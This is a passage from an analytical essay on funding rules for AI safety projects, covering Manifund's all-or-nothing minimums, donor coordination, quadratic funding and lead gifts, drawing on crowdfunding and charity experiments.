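The founder can also pledge the missing money herself, as some founders on the German crowdfunding site Startnext do. Suppose she has $9,000 of a $10,000 minimum with an hour to go. If she pledges $1,000, the project collects the full $10,000. She gets her $1,000 back, less any fees and taxes, and controls $9,000 that would otherwise have gone back to donors. With enough cash, she could do the same when she is $5,000 short. A friend could also make the pledge for her and get the money back afterwards,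 and on the project's page this would look like a generous last-minute donation.

This trick is much less useful to a founder with a technical minimum. An organiser who needs $40,000 for a hall and has raised $30,000 gains little by lending herself the other $10,000, because she has to spend it on the hall. If she takes it back, she has to cancel the conference, which will annoy her donors.

Founders who choose their minimum can make it more believable by explaining what they would do with less. AI Safety Camp did this when it described the reduced programme that $15,000 would fund. Its earlier warning that it would not run the tenth edition without funding was less convincing, because it was running the ninth without funding at the time. But the organisers explained that they had used up their savings, which was a good reason to believe the warning.

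AI safety donors have some protection that strangers on a crowdfunding site lack. They can ask the organiser what she would do with half the money, and they may hear if she quietly makes up the shortfall and then does only half the work. Her reputation also matters more when she will ask the same people for money next year.

### What happens when founders can choose the rule

The crowdfunding site Indiegogo has let founders choose between all-or-nothing and keep-it-all funding since 2011, and the vast majority choose keep-it-all, according to *Choice of Design in Crowdfunding AoN vs KiA* (2023). Indiegogo has advised founders to use all-or-nothing when a project needs a strict minimum, as many technology and design projects do because of their manufacturing costs.

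Cumming, Leboeuf and Schwienbacher (2020), in *Crowdfunding Models*, argue that founders who choose all-or-nothing funding signal commitment by accepting the risk of getting nothing. They argue that this encourages people to pledge more, so founders can set larger goals. Burtch, Hong and Liu (2018), in *The Role of Provision Points in Online Crowdfunding*, studied more than 4,000 campaigns on a large American site and found an average goal of over $400,000 for all-or-nothing campaigns and $72,000 for the rest. But the difference may arise because people with expensive projects choose all-or-nothing. The all-or-nothing campaigns were also longer, offered more rewards and more often involved technology or games.

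Every project on Manifund is all-or-nothing, so a founder can't show confidence by choosing that rule, but she can still do so by setting a high minimum. This signal is weak if donors suspect she would cover a shortfall herself.

Burtch and colleagues had unusually good data on how donors respond to the running total. The site gave them records of 281,300 visits over three months in late 2012 and early 2013, including visits by people who gave nothing. About 37% of visits ended in a contribution. The researchers compared visits to the same campaign at different times to see how the chance of giving changed as the total rose. The table combines their estimates for each rule and shows the change in that chance, in percentage points, compared with visits when the campaign had raised less than 5% of its goal.

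| Raised so far | Keep-it-all, whole campaign | All-or-nothing, whole campaign | Keep-it-all, final third | All-or-nothing, final third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10% | +2 | −2 | +5 | +53 |
| 20–25% | +3 | −2 | +10 | +49 |
| 95–100% | +12 | +4 | +25 | +58 |
| 100–105% | +3 | −1 | +15 | +53 |

Over the whole campaign, visitors paid less attention to the running total when the project was all-or-nothing. Burtch and colleagues suggest that a visitor who knows she will get a refund has less reason to check whether others are giving enough. The pattern reversed in the final third, they think because the total had become a better guide to whether the project would reach its target.

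The reversal is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the difference in the final third of all-or-nothing campaigns is between projects that had raised less than 5% of their goal and projects that had raised more. Visitors were about as likely to give at 10% as at 95%. They seem to have given up on projects with almost nothing and paid little attention to how close the others were. Changes of 50 points are also suspiciously large, and probably depend on a few campaigns that had hardly any money late on and then got some.

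The study can't establish whether all-or-nothing campaigns raise more money. Each campaign keeps the same rule throughout, so comparing visits to a single campaign can't show what would have happened under the other rule. The founders also chose their own rules, and when the economists compared only similar visits, the results were in the same direction but weaker.

### Giving near the line

In keep-it-all campaigns, visitors' likelihood of giving also increased most when the total was just short of the goal. A visitor was 12 points more likely to give when the total was between 95% and 100% of the goal, and only 3 points more likely once it had passed 100%. These founders would keep the money either way, so no pledges were at risk. Some people apparently just like to help a project reach its target.

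Li and Wang (2019), in *Threshold Effects on Backer Motivations in Reward-Based Crowdfunding*, found a similar pattern in Kickstarter's all-or-nothing campaigns. They recorded support for 1,058 successful projects every two hours. The number of backers rose sharply in the last few hours before a project reached its threshold, and was substantially higher in the few days before than in the few days after. Both effects were stronger for projects that benefit the public, which Li and Wang see as evidence that backers want to help.

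That is less encouraging for AI safety, where most projects are public goods, than it might seem. All 1,058 projects succeeded, so the data leave out any that got close and stalled. A burst of pledges for some other reason, such as a mention on a popular blog, will also tend to carry a project over its threshold, so the burst appears just before the threshold even if nobody cared about reaching it. The drop in support afterwards is harder to explain this way if the burst was short.

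If donors do lose interest once a project is certain to go ahead, a low minimum can leave it short of money. A founder who needs $90,000 but sets the minimum at $20,000 gets the surge of donations early, and later donors no longer have the satisfaction of saving the project. But giving doesn't always stop once the minimum is met. AI Safety Camp's tenth edition raised more than twice its $28,000 threshold.

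An expert donor may react differently from a Kickstarter backer. If a project has raised $19,000 of its $20,000 minimum, her $1,000 releases the full $20,000, but this changes the outcome only if nobody else would have given the last $1,000. When several people are watching the same page, somebody else probably would. She can do more by first asking other donors whether they plan to give, which is often possible in AI safety.

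### How many projects reach their minimum

Manifund doesn't publish how many proposals reach their minimum. As of November 2026, it counted 520 funded projects but gave no number for those that failed. It also lists 540 projects under technical AI safety and 374 under AI governance, but these figures include projects at every stage, and a project can appear under both.

According to its review of 2023, Manifund received 150 proposals through its open call that year and funded 54 grants in total, so at most roughly 36% of the proposals succeeded. The true figure must be lower, because regrantors had found some of the funded projects themselves.

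The 2024 ACX Grants impact market comes closer to measuring minimums directly. Scott Alexander first gave $1.35 million to 33 applicants, and those he didn't fund could then look for investors on Manifund. Investors bought shares in a project and would get part of any prize a funder later awarded it, but they had to give that money to charity. The market opened with more than 50 proposals. Investors brought 12 of them to their minimums, for about $50,000 in total, or a little over $4,000 per project on average.

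Fewer than a quarter of the projects therefore succeeded, though Manifund noted that many of the obviously good ones had already received direct grants. The investors were also betting on future prizes, so they may have chosen differently from ordinary donors. AI safety was only a small part of the market, which also included projects on chicken law and psychiatry.

Projects that attracted early interest often still missed their minimum. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* listed 19 projects that had some money or votes but were still short, and nine of them eventually reached their minimum. These included the first year of AI Safety Tokyo and plans to publish a book on education and to convert a hybrid car to chip wood. Those that failed included research on how advanced AI might disrupt the economy, a plan to grow human blood vessels in a laboratory,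 and an online science platform with a $10,000 minimum, more than twice the average sum that the 12 successful projects raised.

Halfway through, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. They directed about $17,000 in total, including $5,000 that a donor gave to one of them. Most projects needed more than $500, so the volunteers had to agree on where to put their money. Manifund set up a chat channel, but most volunteers didn't find it useful, and Manifund later thought a video call might have helped. Every project page showed the minimum and the running total, but this wasn't enough for the volunteers to coordinate.

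### Who gains and who loses

Small projects have a clear advantage because they need fewer donors to reach their minimum. About 40 individuals gave a total of $95,000 through Manifund's open call in 2023, an average of roughly $2,400. At that average, three donors could meet a $5,000 minimum, but a $60,000 compute run would need about 25, more than half of everyone who gave.

A small project may need only one donor if that donor is a regrantor. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, about three quarters of which were for $10,000 or less. The average grant was close to $14,000, enough to cover Matthew Farr's $10,920 minimum. Some regrantors fund much larger projects alone. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney. The minimum no longer helps donors coordinate when one person can pay all of it.

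A small project can still go unfunded if nobody knows its founder. In February 2026, nine of the 20 projects on Manifund's page for global catastrophic risks had raised nothing, including one seeking only $2,500. Their minimums had made no difference, since there was no money to return. On the same page, the research group Forethought had raised $365,000 towards a goal of $3.25 million. All of it came from five regrantors, and the largest contributor, Neel Nanda, had asked Forethought to apply. Manifund has noticed that its regrantors generally prefer projects they initiate themselves.

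Founders of divisible projects can also protect themselves by setting a low minimum. A researcher who can use one month's salary loses little by setting her minimum there, even if she hopes to raise twelve months' worth. The all-or-nothing rule then works almost like keep-it-all for her. A founder with a large technical minimum can't do this, although her donors most need a refund if she falls short.

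None of these advantages has much to do with merit. In the Manifold Community Fund, the projects that Manifund later considered the best had raised no money in advance. Their creators did the work anyway and won prizes for it afterwards. They could do this because they were mostly writing software in their own time.

The minimum is probably hardest on an unknown researcher who needs $60,000 for a single experiment. She may attract $20,000 from people who understand the idea and then have to give it all back. Letting her keep the $20,000 wouldn't help if it can't pay for the experiment. If a small pilot can show anything useful, she could ask for $5,000 to run one and use the results to approach a larger funder.

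## When several projects compete for the same donors

A minimum protects donors from paying for half a project, but when several projects have minimums, donors also have to agree on which one to back. Suppose ten donors have $10,000 each and three projects each have a $60,000 minimum. If the donors split three, three and four, the projects raise $30,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and all of them fail. The donors get back $100,000, which would have paid for any one of the projects with $40,000 left over.

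If each minimum were $30,000, the same pledges would fund all three projects. If the higher minimums are technical, they haven't reduced the amount of research done, because $30,000 would have bought nothing. But if each founder could have done six months of useful work for that sum, the field has lost eighteen months of research because the donors failed to agree.

A 3/3/4 split isn't unusually bad luck, because if each donor picks one of the three projects at random, the chance that any project reaches $60,000 is only 23%. With two projects to choose from, the chance is 75%. With three projects and $30,000 minimums, at least one project always reaches its minimum, and on average 2.1 do.

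A running total helps if donors act on it early enough. When seven donors have pledged and the leading project has $30,000, the remaining three donors can still bring it to its minimum by joining. If nine donors have already split evenly among three projects, the tenth can't get any of them funded.

### Why donors look for a mark

A donor in this position has to consider what the others will do as well as which project is best. Suppose she expects project A to do $200,000 worth of good and project B to do $120,000 worth. If her pledge has a 20% chance of getting A funded and a 60% chance of getting B funded, its expected value is $40,000 with A and $72,000 with B, so she should back B. If all ten donors reason like this, they will fund B even though they all think A is better.

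B may have looked more likely to succeed only because it was at the top of the page or had a famous founder. Economists call such a feature a focal point, an idea they trace to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960. It works because each donor expects the others to notice it too, so it doesn't have to be related to merit.

### One project or four

Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, tested this on 240 people in Bologna, mainly undergraduates. They played in anonymous groups of four for 12 rounds and couldn't talk to each other. In each round, everyone had 55 tokens, which they could keep for two points each or put into a shared project. If a project received at least 132 of the group's 220 tokens, every member got one point for each token in it, plus a bonus. If it received fewer, those tokens were lost.

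No group had enough tokens to fund two projects. With the usual bonus of 30, members earned 206 points each if every member put 33 tokens into the same project, and 110 each if nobody gave anything.

| Projects on offer | Success in round 1 | Success in all rounds | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 81% | 189 |
| Four identical | 0% | 48% | 143 |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 75% | 81% | 188 |
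| Four identical, one suggested at random | 58% | 63% | 166 |
| Four, one with a lower bonus | 0% | 38% | 130 |

With four identical projects, none of the 12 groups funded anything in the first round. People also gave an average of 28 tokens instead of 37, so the extra projects reduced the total as well as dividing it. The problem disappeared when one project was plainly better than the rest.

The random suggestion was a message on the screen naming one of the four projects. Almost everyone who gave followed it. Over all rounds, the success rate was 48% without a suggestion and 63% with one, a difference that could be chance. The difference in the first four rounds was much clearer, at 27% and 63%, because groups without a suggestion needed those rounds to settle on a project. Donors in a real campaign are more like the students in the early rounds, because they don't get 12 attempts with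 the same people and projects.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. One project had a bonus of 30 and the other three had a bonus of 40. The students went after the extra 10 points but couldn't agree on which of the three better projects to fund, and more than a third of them ended up with less than they would have earned by giving nothing. If they had all funded the project with the bonus of 30, which was the obvious choice because it was different from the rest, they would probably have done about as well as the groups with only one project.

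This suggests that people won't give to a marked project if they can see it is worse. But the students could read each project's bonus on the screen. AI safety donors have no such number and often disagree about which project is best, so they may rely more on marks.

The students also lost their tokens when a project failed, while Manifund returns pledges. Corazzini and colleagues expect that refunds would make people keep trying longer but wouldn't remove the problem. AI safety donors can also talk to each other, which should help more. However, the volunteers in the ACX Grants market had a chat channel and still found it hard to agree.

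The economists also gave each student four times as many tokens while leaving the thresholds alone, which has much the same effect as lowering every minimum. Groups could now afford all four projects. They funded at least one 77% of the time, but all four only 24%. Students gave 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% when there was a single project. Any student could pay for a project alone, so some probably waited for somebody else to do it. Lower minimums make it easier to agree but bring back some of the free-riding.

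### Following the richest donor

Later experiments gave participants more reasons to disagree. In *Coordinated selection of collective action*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) gave the four members of each group different incomes, from 34 to 76 tokens, and different favourite projects. Each member's favourite paid a bonus of 39 to that member and 27 to each of the others, so the four favourites were equally valuable to the group.

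Groups with unequal incomes funded a project 57% of the time, and about 96% of the funded projects were the richest member's favourite. The other members already preferred that project in the first round, before they had seen the richest member give anything, perhaps because they guessed that most of the tokens would go there. Groups whose members had different favourites but equal incomes funded a project only 34% of the time.

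AI safety donors could easily do the same, since one funder provides more than half of the field's money and its preferences are fairly well known. But a funder that can pay a project's whole minimum doesn't need small donors to guess what it likes. The experiment is closer to a case where a wealthy donor can cover much of the minimum but not all of it.

The timing of the richest member's contribution also matters. Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025), in *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, had 360 people choose among 12 projects. One member of each group had 76 tokens and the other three had 48 each. In some groups those three shared one favourite project, and in others they had three equally good favourites to choose from. The table shows how often groups funded at least one project.

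| When the richest member gave | Others had three favourites | Others shared one favourite |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the others | 48% | 59% |
| First | 76% | 71% |
| Last | 63% | 79% |

An early gift from the richest member helped most when the other members had no single favourite, and it largely decided which project won. After such a gift, groups funded the richest member's favourite in 60% of rounds and one of the others' favourites in 16%, compared with 34% and 14% when everyone gave at once. When the others shared a favourite, groups were more likely to fund that one, whether the richest member gave early or everyone gave at once.

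All the favourites were again worth the same in total, so following the richest member did no harm. The experiment couldn't show how often people would follow a rich donor to a worse project. The Bologna students' refusal to settle for a lower bonus suggests they would resist if the project were obviously worse.

Evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. In *Crowdfunding Conservation (and Other Public Goods)*, Ansink, Koetse and colleagues (2022) built a website much like a real crowdfunding platform and tested seed money and decoys, which are projects added to make another look better. Only some of their treatments affected coordination. Ansink's earlier summary, in *Crowdfunding public goods, an experiment*, was more positive, reporting better coordination and more early giving over a four-day campaign, with similar results for real conservation projects.

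Refund bonuses can help too. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) found that the bonuses substantially increased the success rate when people could support several projects, and that the gains were greater than the cost. But if every project offers the same bonus, donors still have to choose between them. In the example with ten donors, if they split 3/3/4, no project would be funded, and a 10% bonus on all three would cost the founders $10,000 in total. If only one founder offered a bonus, donors might converge on that project.

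### Giving the money to an intermediary

Donors can avoid guessing by giving their money to one person who chooses for them. With the full $100,000, she could fund one of the three projects outright and ask the other founders what they could do with the remaining $40,000.

Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2020), in *Delegation and Coordination with Threshold Public Goods*, tested this with students in Milan, using the same tokens and threshold as in Bologna. Four of the 12 projects had the higher bonus of 30. The computer changed which four in rounds 5 and 9, so groups had to coordinate again. In some groups, it also picked one member each round to be an intermediary, and the others could give that person any number of their tokens. Depending on the group, the intermediary could keep these tokens or had to put them into projects.

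| Share of groups that funded a project | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 12 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 0% | 0% | 6% | 50% | 39% |
| Intermediary free to keep the tokens | 39% | 22% | 17% | 11% | 30% |
| Intermediary had to pass them on | 50% | 67% | 67% | 44% | 66% |

An intermediary who had to pass the tokens on helped most just after the good projects changed. By round 12, the groups without one had caught up. Over the whole session, having such an intermediary raised average earnings by about 22%, which would more than cover the 14.5% that United Way, a large American charity that pools donations, spends on administration.

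Intermediaries who were free to keep the tokens did so 37% of the time, and usually kept everything. Most of them had too few tokens to reach the threshold anyway, so passing them on would have wasted them. But the other members didn't like it, and the average number of tokens they handed over fell from 76 in the first round to 21 in the last.

When there was only one project to fund, the rule raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points, compared with 27 when there were several. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping donors choose between projects. The exact percentages are less reliable, because groups with one project and no intermediary succeeded 54% of the time in Milan but 81% of the time in Bologna under the same rules.

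A regrantor's budget is closer to the version of the experiment with the rule, because donors provide it for grants. But the rule only required intermediaries to spend the tokens on projects, and the students all agreed on which projects were good. AI safety donors have to trust an intermediary's judgement as well as her honesty.

An intermediary may also know less than the donors know together. Suppose nine donors each have a 70% chance of recognising the better of two projects. If they judge independently, a majority will pick the better project 90% of the time. An intermediary with the same 70% chance would do worse by deciding alone. She could make up for this by asking the donors what they think, or by spending more time investigating than any of them could.

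### Paying for breadth of support

In quadratic funding, donors still choose which projects to support, and a shared pool adds more money to projects that many people support. Manifund tried this in August 2024 with EA Community Choice, a $200,000 round for projects that serve the effective altruism (EA) community. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

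An anonymous donor provided the money. Half of it went to members of the community to give away. Each could claim $100, plus another $100 for each of seven kinds of involvement, such as organising a local group or working for an EA organisation. According to one donor, this money ran out within hours. Manifund set aside the other $100,000 to match the donations, in proportion to a score for each project:

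score = (√*g*₁ + √*g*₂ + … + √*g*ₙ)²

where each *g* is one person's gift. Ten gifts of $10 give a score of (10 × √10)² = 1,000, while one gift of $100 gives a score of 100. Both projects have raised $100, but the one with ten donors gets ten times as much from the pool. When all the gifts are the same size, the score is simply the total raised multiplied by the number of donors.

The formula is meant to correct free-riding. In the earlier example of ten donors and a $10,920 piece of research, each dollar was worth only 27 cents to the person who gave it. Suppose a quadratic pool is large enough to top up every project to its full score. If the ten donors give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by about $10. She then gets about $2.75 of benefit, as much as the whole group gets from an unmatched dollar, so she has a good reason to give.

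The theory behind quadratic funding assumes that donors act independently and that the matching pool can grow as they give more. Manifund called the method "theoretically optimal" for this kind of matching, but its pool was fixed, so a larger match for one project meant a smaller one for the others. A reader of Manifund's announcement worked out an example in which a donor who likes two charities equally does better by giving everything to one of them.

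Quadratic funding is also a poor way to get projects over high minimums. After the 3/3/4 split, the leading project needs another $20,000, which a donor could give directly. A quadratic pool would need $42,500 to provide the same amount, because more than half of it would go to the other two projects, which would still fall short at $41,250 each.

The formula even encourages donors to spread their money thinly. A new donor who gives $1 to the project with ten $10 gifts raises its score by 64, but if the donor who gave $100 to the other project adds another dollar, that project's score rises by only 1. Small gifts to many projects are fine when minimums are low, as in Manifund's round, where a project needed only $500 unless it asked for more. They're much less useful to a project that needs $60,000.

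A high score shows that many people like a project, but popularity is only loosely related to merit. If five specialists each give $1,000 to a technical experiment, its score is 25,000. If 100 people each give $50 to a popular meetup, it also raises $5,000, but its score is 500,000. The specialists may be the only people who can judge the experiment. The formula also doesn't count opposition from people who think a project is harmful. Manifund considered letting them pay to move money away from it but was inclined not to, partly because of the drama this might cause.

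### Trading gifts and inventing donors

Because the score depends on the number of donors, a donor can raise it by appearing to be several people. Someone with $100 can raise her favourite project's score from 100 to 1,000 by donating $10 herself and giving nine friends $10 each to donate to it. Fake accounts would have been even more effective in Manifund's round, because each could claim another $100 to give away. Ten accounts giving $100 each to one project would produce a score of 10,000.

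Two founders can also trade donations. If each gives $100 to their own project, both projects score 100. If each moves $1 to the other's project, both score about 120, though each still receives $100 in total. If they split their gifts equally, both score 200.

Manifund watched for suspicious sign-ups, made every donation public and reserved the right to step in if people abused the rules. It mostly trusted people's own accounts of how involved they were in the community. Austin Chen wasn't very worried, because the sums were small and nobody could withdraw the money for themselves. However, people could give to projects they worked on if they disclosed their involvement.

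Some participants may not have known that trading gifts was a problem. One commenter warned that many people would consider it normal and asked for clearer rules, and another had assumed it was basically fine. A quadratic round for AI safety would need to set rules on this in advance. Its donors would often know the founders and each other, so it would be hard to distinguish agreed trades from gifts between researchers who admired each other's work.

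## Lead gifts and matching offers

In the experiments with 12 projects, groups were more likely to fund something when their richest member gave first. Charities try to get the same effect by announcing a lead gift, also called seed money, before they ask everyone else.

Suppose a well-known researcher gives $20,000 to a project with a $40,000 minimum. Her gift might increase later giving because the project then needs less to reach its minimum, because other donors take the gift as a sign of quality, or because it draws attention to the project's page. These explanations lead to different predictions about later giving.

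| If the gift works by | Later giving should |
|---|---|
| Shortening the distance | Rise just as much if the founder quietly cuts the minimum by $20,000 |
| Vouching for quality | Rise more if the donor is an expert who has looked into the project, and not at all if everyone already knows what it is worth |
| Drawing attention | Rise because more people visit the page, with each visitor no more likely to give than before |

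Attention is the hardest of these to study, because most field experiments use letters to a fixed list of people. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) gives some evidence from a 20-hour American telethon, which raised $771 an hour when local presenters read out donors' names and pledges, and $412 an hour when they didn't. But some viewers may have pledged to hear their own names, and the presenters read out more pledges in the last three hours because they had noticed that it worked.

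### When a lead gift puts the minimum within reach

In 1998 the economist James Andreoni argued that lead gifts work by reducing the amount still needed to reach the minimum. When a project needs more than any one donor would pay alone, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody gives, as with Tabarrok's dike.

A lead gift removes this equilibrium if it leaves a sum that one donor would be willing to pay alone. If the minimum is *C* and the keenest remaining donor would pay up to *v*, the lead gift *L* has to satisfy

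*L* > *C* − *v*

Suppose a conference needs $40,000 for its hall, and the most willing donor would pay up to $15,000 to save it. A lead gift of $26,000 leaves $14,000 to raise. She would pay that alone if she had to, so the conference no longer depends on what she expects others to give. A lead gift of $20,000 leaves $20,000 to raise, which no donor would pay alone, so they could still all give nothing if each expects the others to give nothing.

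This condition is very hard to meet for a charity with thousands of small donors. If the most willing donor would give at most $100, the lead gift has to cover all but the last $100. The condition is easier to meet in AI safety, where a single regrantor can often pay the rest.

*Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009) tested Andreoni's idea on pairs of students. The students knew exactly what the project was worth to them, so the first gift could not signal its quality. Each student could give up to ten units, at a cost that rose from 40 cents for the first unit to $1.10 for the last. Once a pair reached the minimum, both students earned 50 cents for every unit given.

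With a minimum of eight units, a student who paid for all eight would spend $5.10 to earn $4. If her partner had already given two, she could supply the other six for $3.30 and still earn $4. When the second student could see the first gift, pairs reached the minimum 76% of the time, compared with 40% when she couldn't, and average earnings were 27% higher.

With a minimum of six units, seeing the first gift didn't help. More than 80% of pairs succeeded either way, partly because students who couldn't see what their partner had given often paid for all six units to be safe. A visible first gift therefore seems most useful when the minimum is hard to reach.

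The first student could also take advantage of going first. With the eight-unit minimum, first givers earned about $1 more per round than second givers because they left most of the cost to their partners. When first givers gave only one unit under the six-unit minimum, about 40% of their partners refused to make up the difference. Small donors might also refuse if a rich funder put in a token sum and left them to find the rest.

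### When a lead gift vouches for quality

Vesterlund's theory is that the lead donor has found out whether the project is any good. In her model, a project is equally likely to be good or worthless, and the first of two donors can pay to learn which. If it is worthless, neither donor gives anything. The table shows how much a good project receives if each donor has $9,000 to split between the project and herself.

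| | First donor gives | Second donor gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the quality | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Both know the project is good | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| The first finds out and the charity announces her gift | $3,860 | $2,570 | $6,430 |

Surprisingly, the project raises more money in the last row than when both donors know it is good. This is because a donor who hadn't investigated might also give $3,000, hoping to persuade the second donor to give more. To prove that she isn't bluffing, the first donor has to give so much that a bluff would not be worthwhile. The second donor then gives less than $3,000, but the total still rises. The announcement therefore reduces free-riding as well as informing the second donor.

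Announcing the gift also gives the first donor more reason to investigate, because her gift can then influence the second donor. She would spend up to about $1,710 on finding out the truth if the charity will announce her gift, but only up to about $450 if it won't.

Good charities gain by announcing the first gift. Worthless ones lose nothing by doing the same, because once a donor has investigated, they get nothing whether or not they announce. A charity's willingness to announce gifts is therefore not evidence of quality, though a large gift is. If investigating is very easy, there is also an equilibrium in which good charities keep the first gift quiet, but they raise less money by doing so.

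How much a donor must give to convince others depends on who the donor is. *Status and Charitable Giving* describes an extension of the theory in which a good charity does best to approach its wealthiest donor first, partly because she has to give more to convince the others. By the same reasoning, $20,000 from a billionaire is weaker evidence of a charity's quality than $20,000 from someone with a modest salary.

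Manifund's pages give donors much of what the theory requires. Where a regrantor has explained her grant, a later donor can judge her argument instead of guessing the project's quality from the size of the gift. But in Vesterlund's model, the lead donor learns the quality for certain, and both donors want the same thing. An AI safety donor who spends a week investigating a project may still be wrong about it, and others may think the work she admires is harmful.

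### The Florida experiment

Fundraising manuals have long recommended lead gifts, and one from 1999 advised charities to have 40% to 50% of the goal pledged before announcing a campaign publicly. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) could not find any measurements to support such advice, so they ran an experiment, reported in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*.

The University of Central Florida wanted computers for a new centre for environmental policy. In late 1999 it wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before. Economists divided the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. Each letter said that the university already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money. The university promised half of the groups a refund if the total fell short, and told the others that it would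 then spend their donations on the centre's other running costs.

| Seed money | Refund if short | Still needed | Households that gave | Average gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $2,700 | 3.4% | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | Yes | $2,700 | 4.0% | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | No | $2,000 | 6.6% | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | Yes | $2,000 | 6.2% | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | No | $1,000 | 8.4% | $35.36 | $1,485 |
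| 67% | Yes | $1,000 | 8.0% | $44.38 | $1,775 |

The two groups with 10% seed money gave $581 between them, and the two with 67% gave $3,260, nearly six times as much. More households gave, and their average gift was larger. The number of gifts above $20 rose from 13 to 69, while the number below $10 fell from 21 to 6. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The promise of a refund increased total giving by 21%. It led to larger gifts but had no clear effect on how many people gave. It also did not affect whether the university could buy the computer, since both groups with 67% seed money raised enough and the other four fell well short. The university had to return $1,242 to two of the refund groups, so it kept $1,775 from the three groups with refunds and $2,492 from the three without. A charity that can use a partial sum may therefore lose money by offering refunds, even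 if they increase giving.

The nearly sixfold increase in gifts is less impressive from the lead donor's point of view. Across the two groups at each level, the university put up $3,400 more in seed money to get $2,679 more in gifts, or about 79 cents for each extra dollar. That is a good return if the lead donor wanted to buy the computers anyway.

The experiment also can't show why seed money worked. A larger lead gift left less to raise and signaled more confidence, so the two explanations predict the same result. Two findings count against Andreoni's theory. Giving rose steadily with the seed money, whereas his theory predicts a sudden jump from nothing to success. Seed money also worked about as well with a refund as without one, though a refund should already have removed most of the fear of giving alone. List and Lucking-Reiley think the lead gift may have signaled quality, as in Vesterlund's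 theory, or given donors an idea of how much was appropriate to give.

No group received a letter without seed money, so the results don't show whether seed money of 10% of the cost is better than none. List and Lucking-Reiley thought it might be worse, if such a small sum looked like a lack of effort. They also expected giving to fall once seed money covered nearly the whole cost. In AI safety, giving may start to fall at a lower share, because donors often look for projects that won't get funded without them. If a large funder has already paid two thirds, these donors may assume that it will pay the rest.

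### Separating distance from quality

Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, came closer to separating the explanations. In 2004 they sent 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club in British Columbia one of four versions of an appeal to help bring the club's environmental lessons to 200 more children. Donors would get a refund if their group fell short of its goal.

| What the letter said | Still needed | Donors | Average gift | Total |
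|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme needs $5,000 | $5,000 | 30 | $45.83 | $1,375 |
| It needs $5,000 and a donor has given $2,500 | $2,500 | 37 | $43.78 | $1,620 |
| It needs $5,000 and a donor will match the first $2,500 | $2,500 | 36 | $34.31 | $1,235 |
| It needs $2,500 (the club quietly covers the rest) | $2,500 | 34 | $27.79 | $945 |

The second and fourth groups were equally far from their targets, but the group that knew about the lead gift gave 71% more. If distance were the whole explanation, the two totals should have been similar.

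But the fourth letter also made the programme look half as expensive, and people may have taken the low price as a sign that it was less valuable. The fairest comparison for an ordinary fundraiser is between the first two letters, where the lead gift brought in 18% more. With only 30 donors in one group and 37 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The economists ran a similar experiment with students who knew what the project would pay them. A lead gift didn't increase giving, as one would expect if lead gifts work mainly by signaling a project's quality.

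Donazzan, Erkal and Koh, in *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, found that a lead gift could attract more donors without raising the average gift. In 2009 they wrote to 24,000 Australian households for a small charity that ran a telephone counselling service. Among households not promised a refund, 11 out of 4,000 gave without a lead gift, and 33 out of 4,000 gave when an anonymous donor had offered to pay half. Donazzan and colleagues suggest that the lead gift made the charity look better but also reduced the amount still needed. Their evidence is thin, since only 150 people gave in the whole experiment and no group reached its minimum.

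These experiments give good evidence that an announced lead gift can attract more donors to a charity they don't know well, and weaker evidence that it does so because it signals the charity's quality. They all involved letters to people who mostly gave less than $50. Other researchers have since made first gifts to randomly chosen Kickstarter projects, which is closer to what happens on a public AI safety page. An experienced AI safety donor may already have her own view of a project or can ask the lead donor about it, so the results probably apply better to newcomers, such as laboratory employees who have money to give but don't yet know the field.

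### What wealthy donors did

Many of those newcomers will be much richer than the households in Florida. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List, 2016) studied 5,675 potential donors to the University of Chicago's business school, half of whom could afford to give more than about $25,000 a year. In autumn 2009, Steven Levitt sent all of them a letter asking for a donation. Some also received a signed copy of his new book, an invitation to a talk, or both. Others learned that a donor would match their gifts 1:1 or 2:1 until the end of the year.

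Over the next three and a half years, people who received any of these extras gave over $8,000 more on average than those who received only the letter. They were no more likely to give, but those who gave made larger gifts. Nearly all of the increase came after the matching offers had expired. Levin and colleagues think the extras made the fundraising drive look like a high-quality effort.

The result is weak evidence that wealthy donors respond to signals of quality. One person in the 2:1 group gave $10 million, and leaving him out cuts the estimated effect by about half. Counting every gift above $1 million as exactly $1 million reduces it much further. An invitation to the talk also seemed to increase giving a lot, but an invitation with a free book didn't, and it is hard to see why adding a book would make the school look worse. A few very large gifts probably fell by chance in the groups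 that appeared to give more.

The same problem would arise in any experiment measuring the effect of lead gifts among AI safety's largest donors. When a few people give most of the money, one person's decision can outweigh the effect of the lead gift.

### Does a match work better than a gift?

A matching offer is a lead gift that the matcher pays only as other people give. With a 1:1 match, a donor can get $100 to a project by giving $50, and with a 2:1 match, by giving about $33. If donors responded to matches as shoppers do to discounts, a more generous match should bring in more money.

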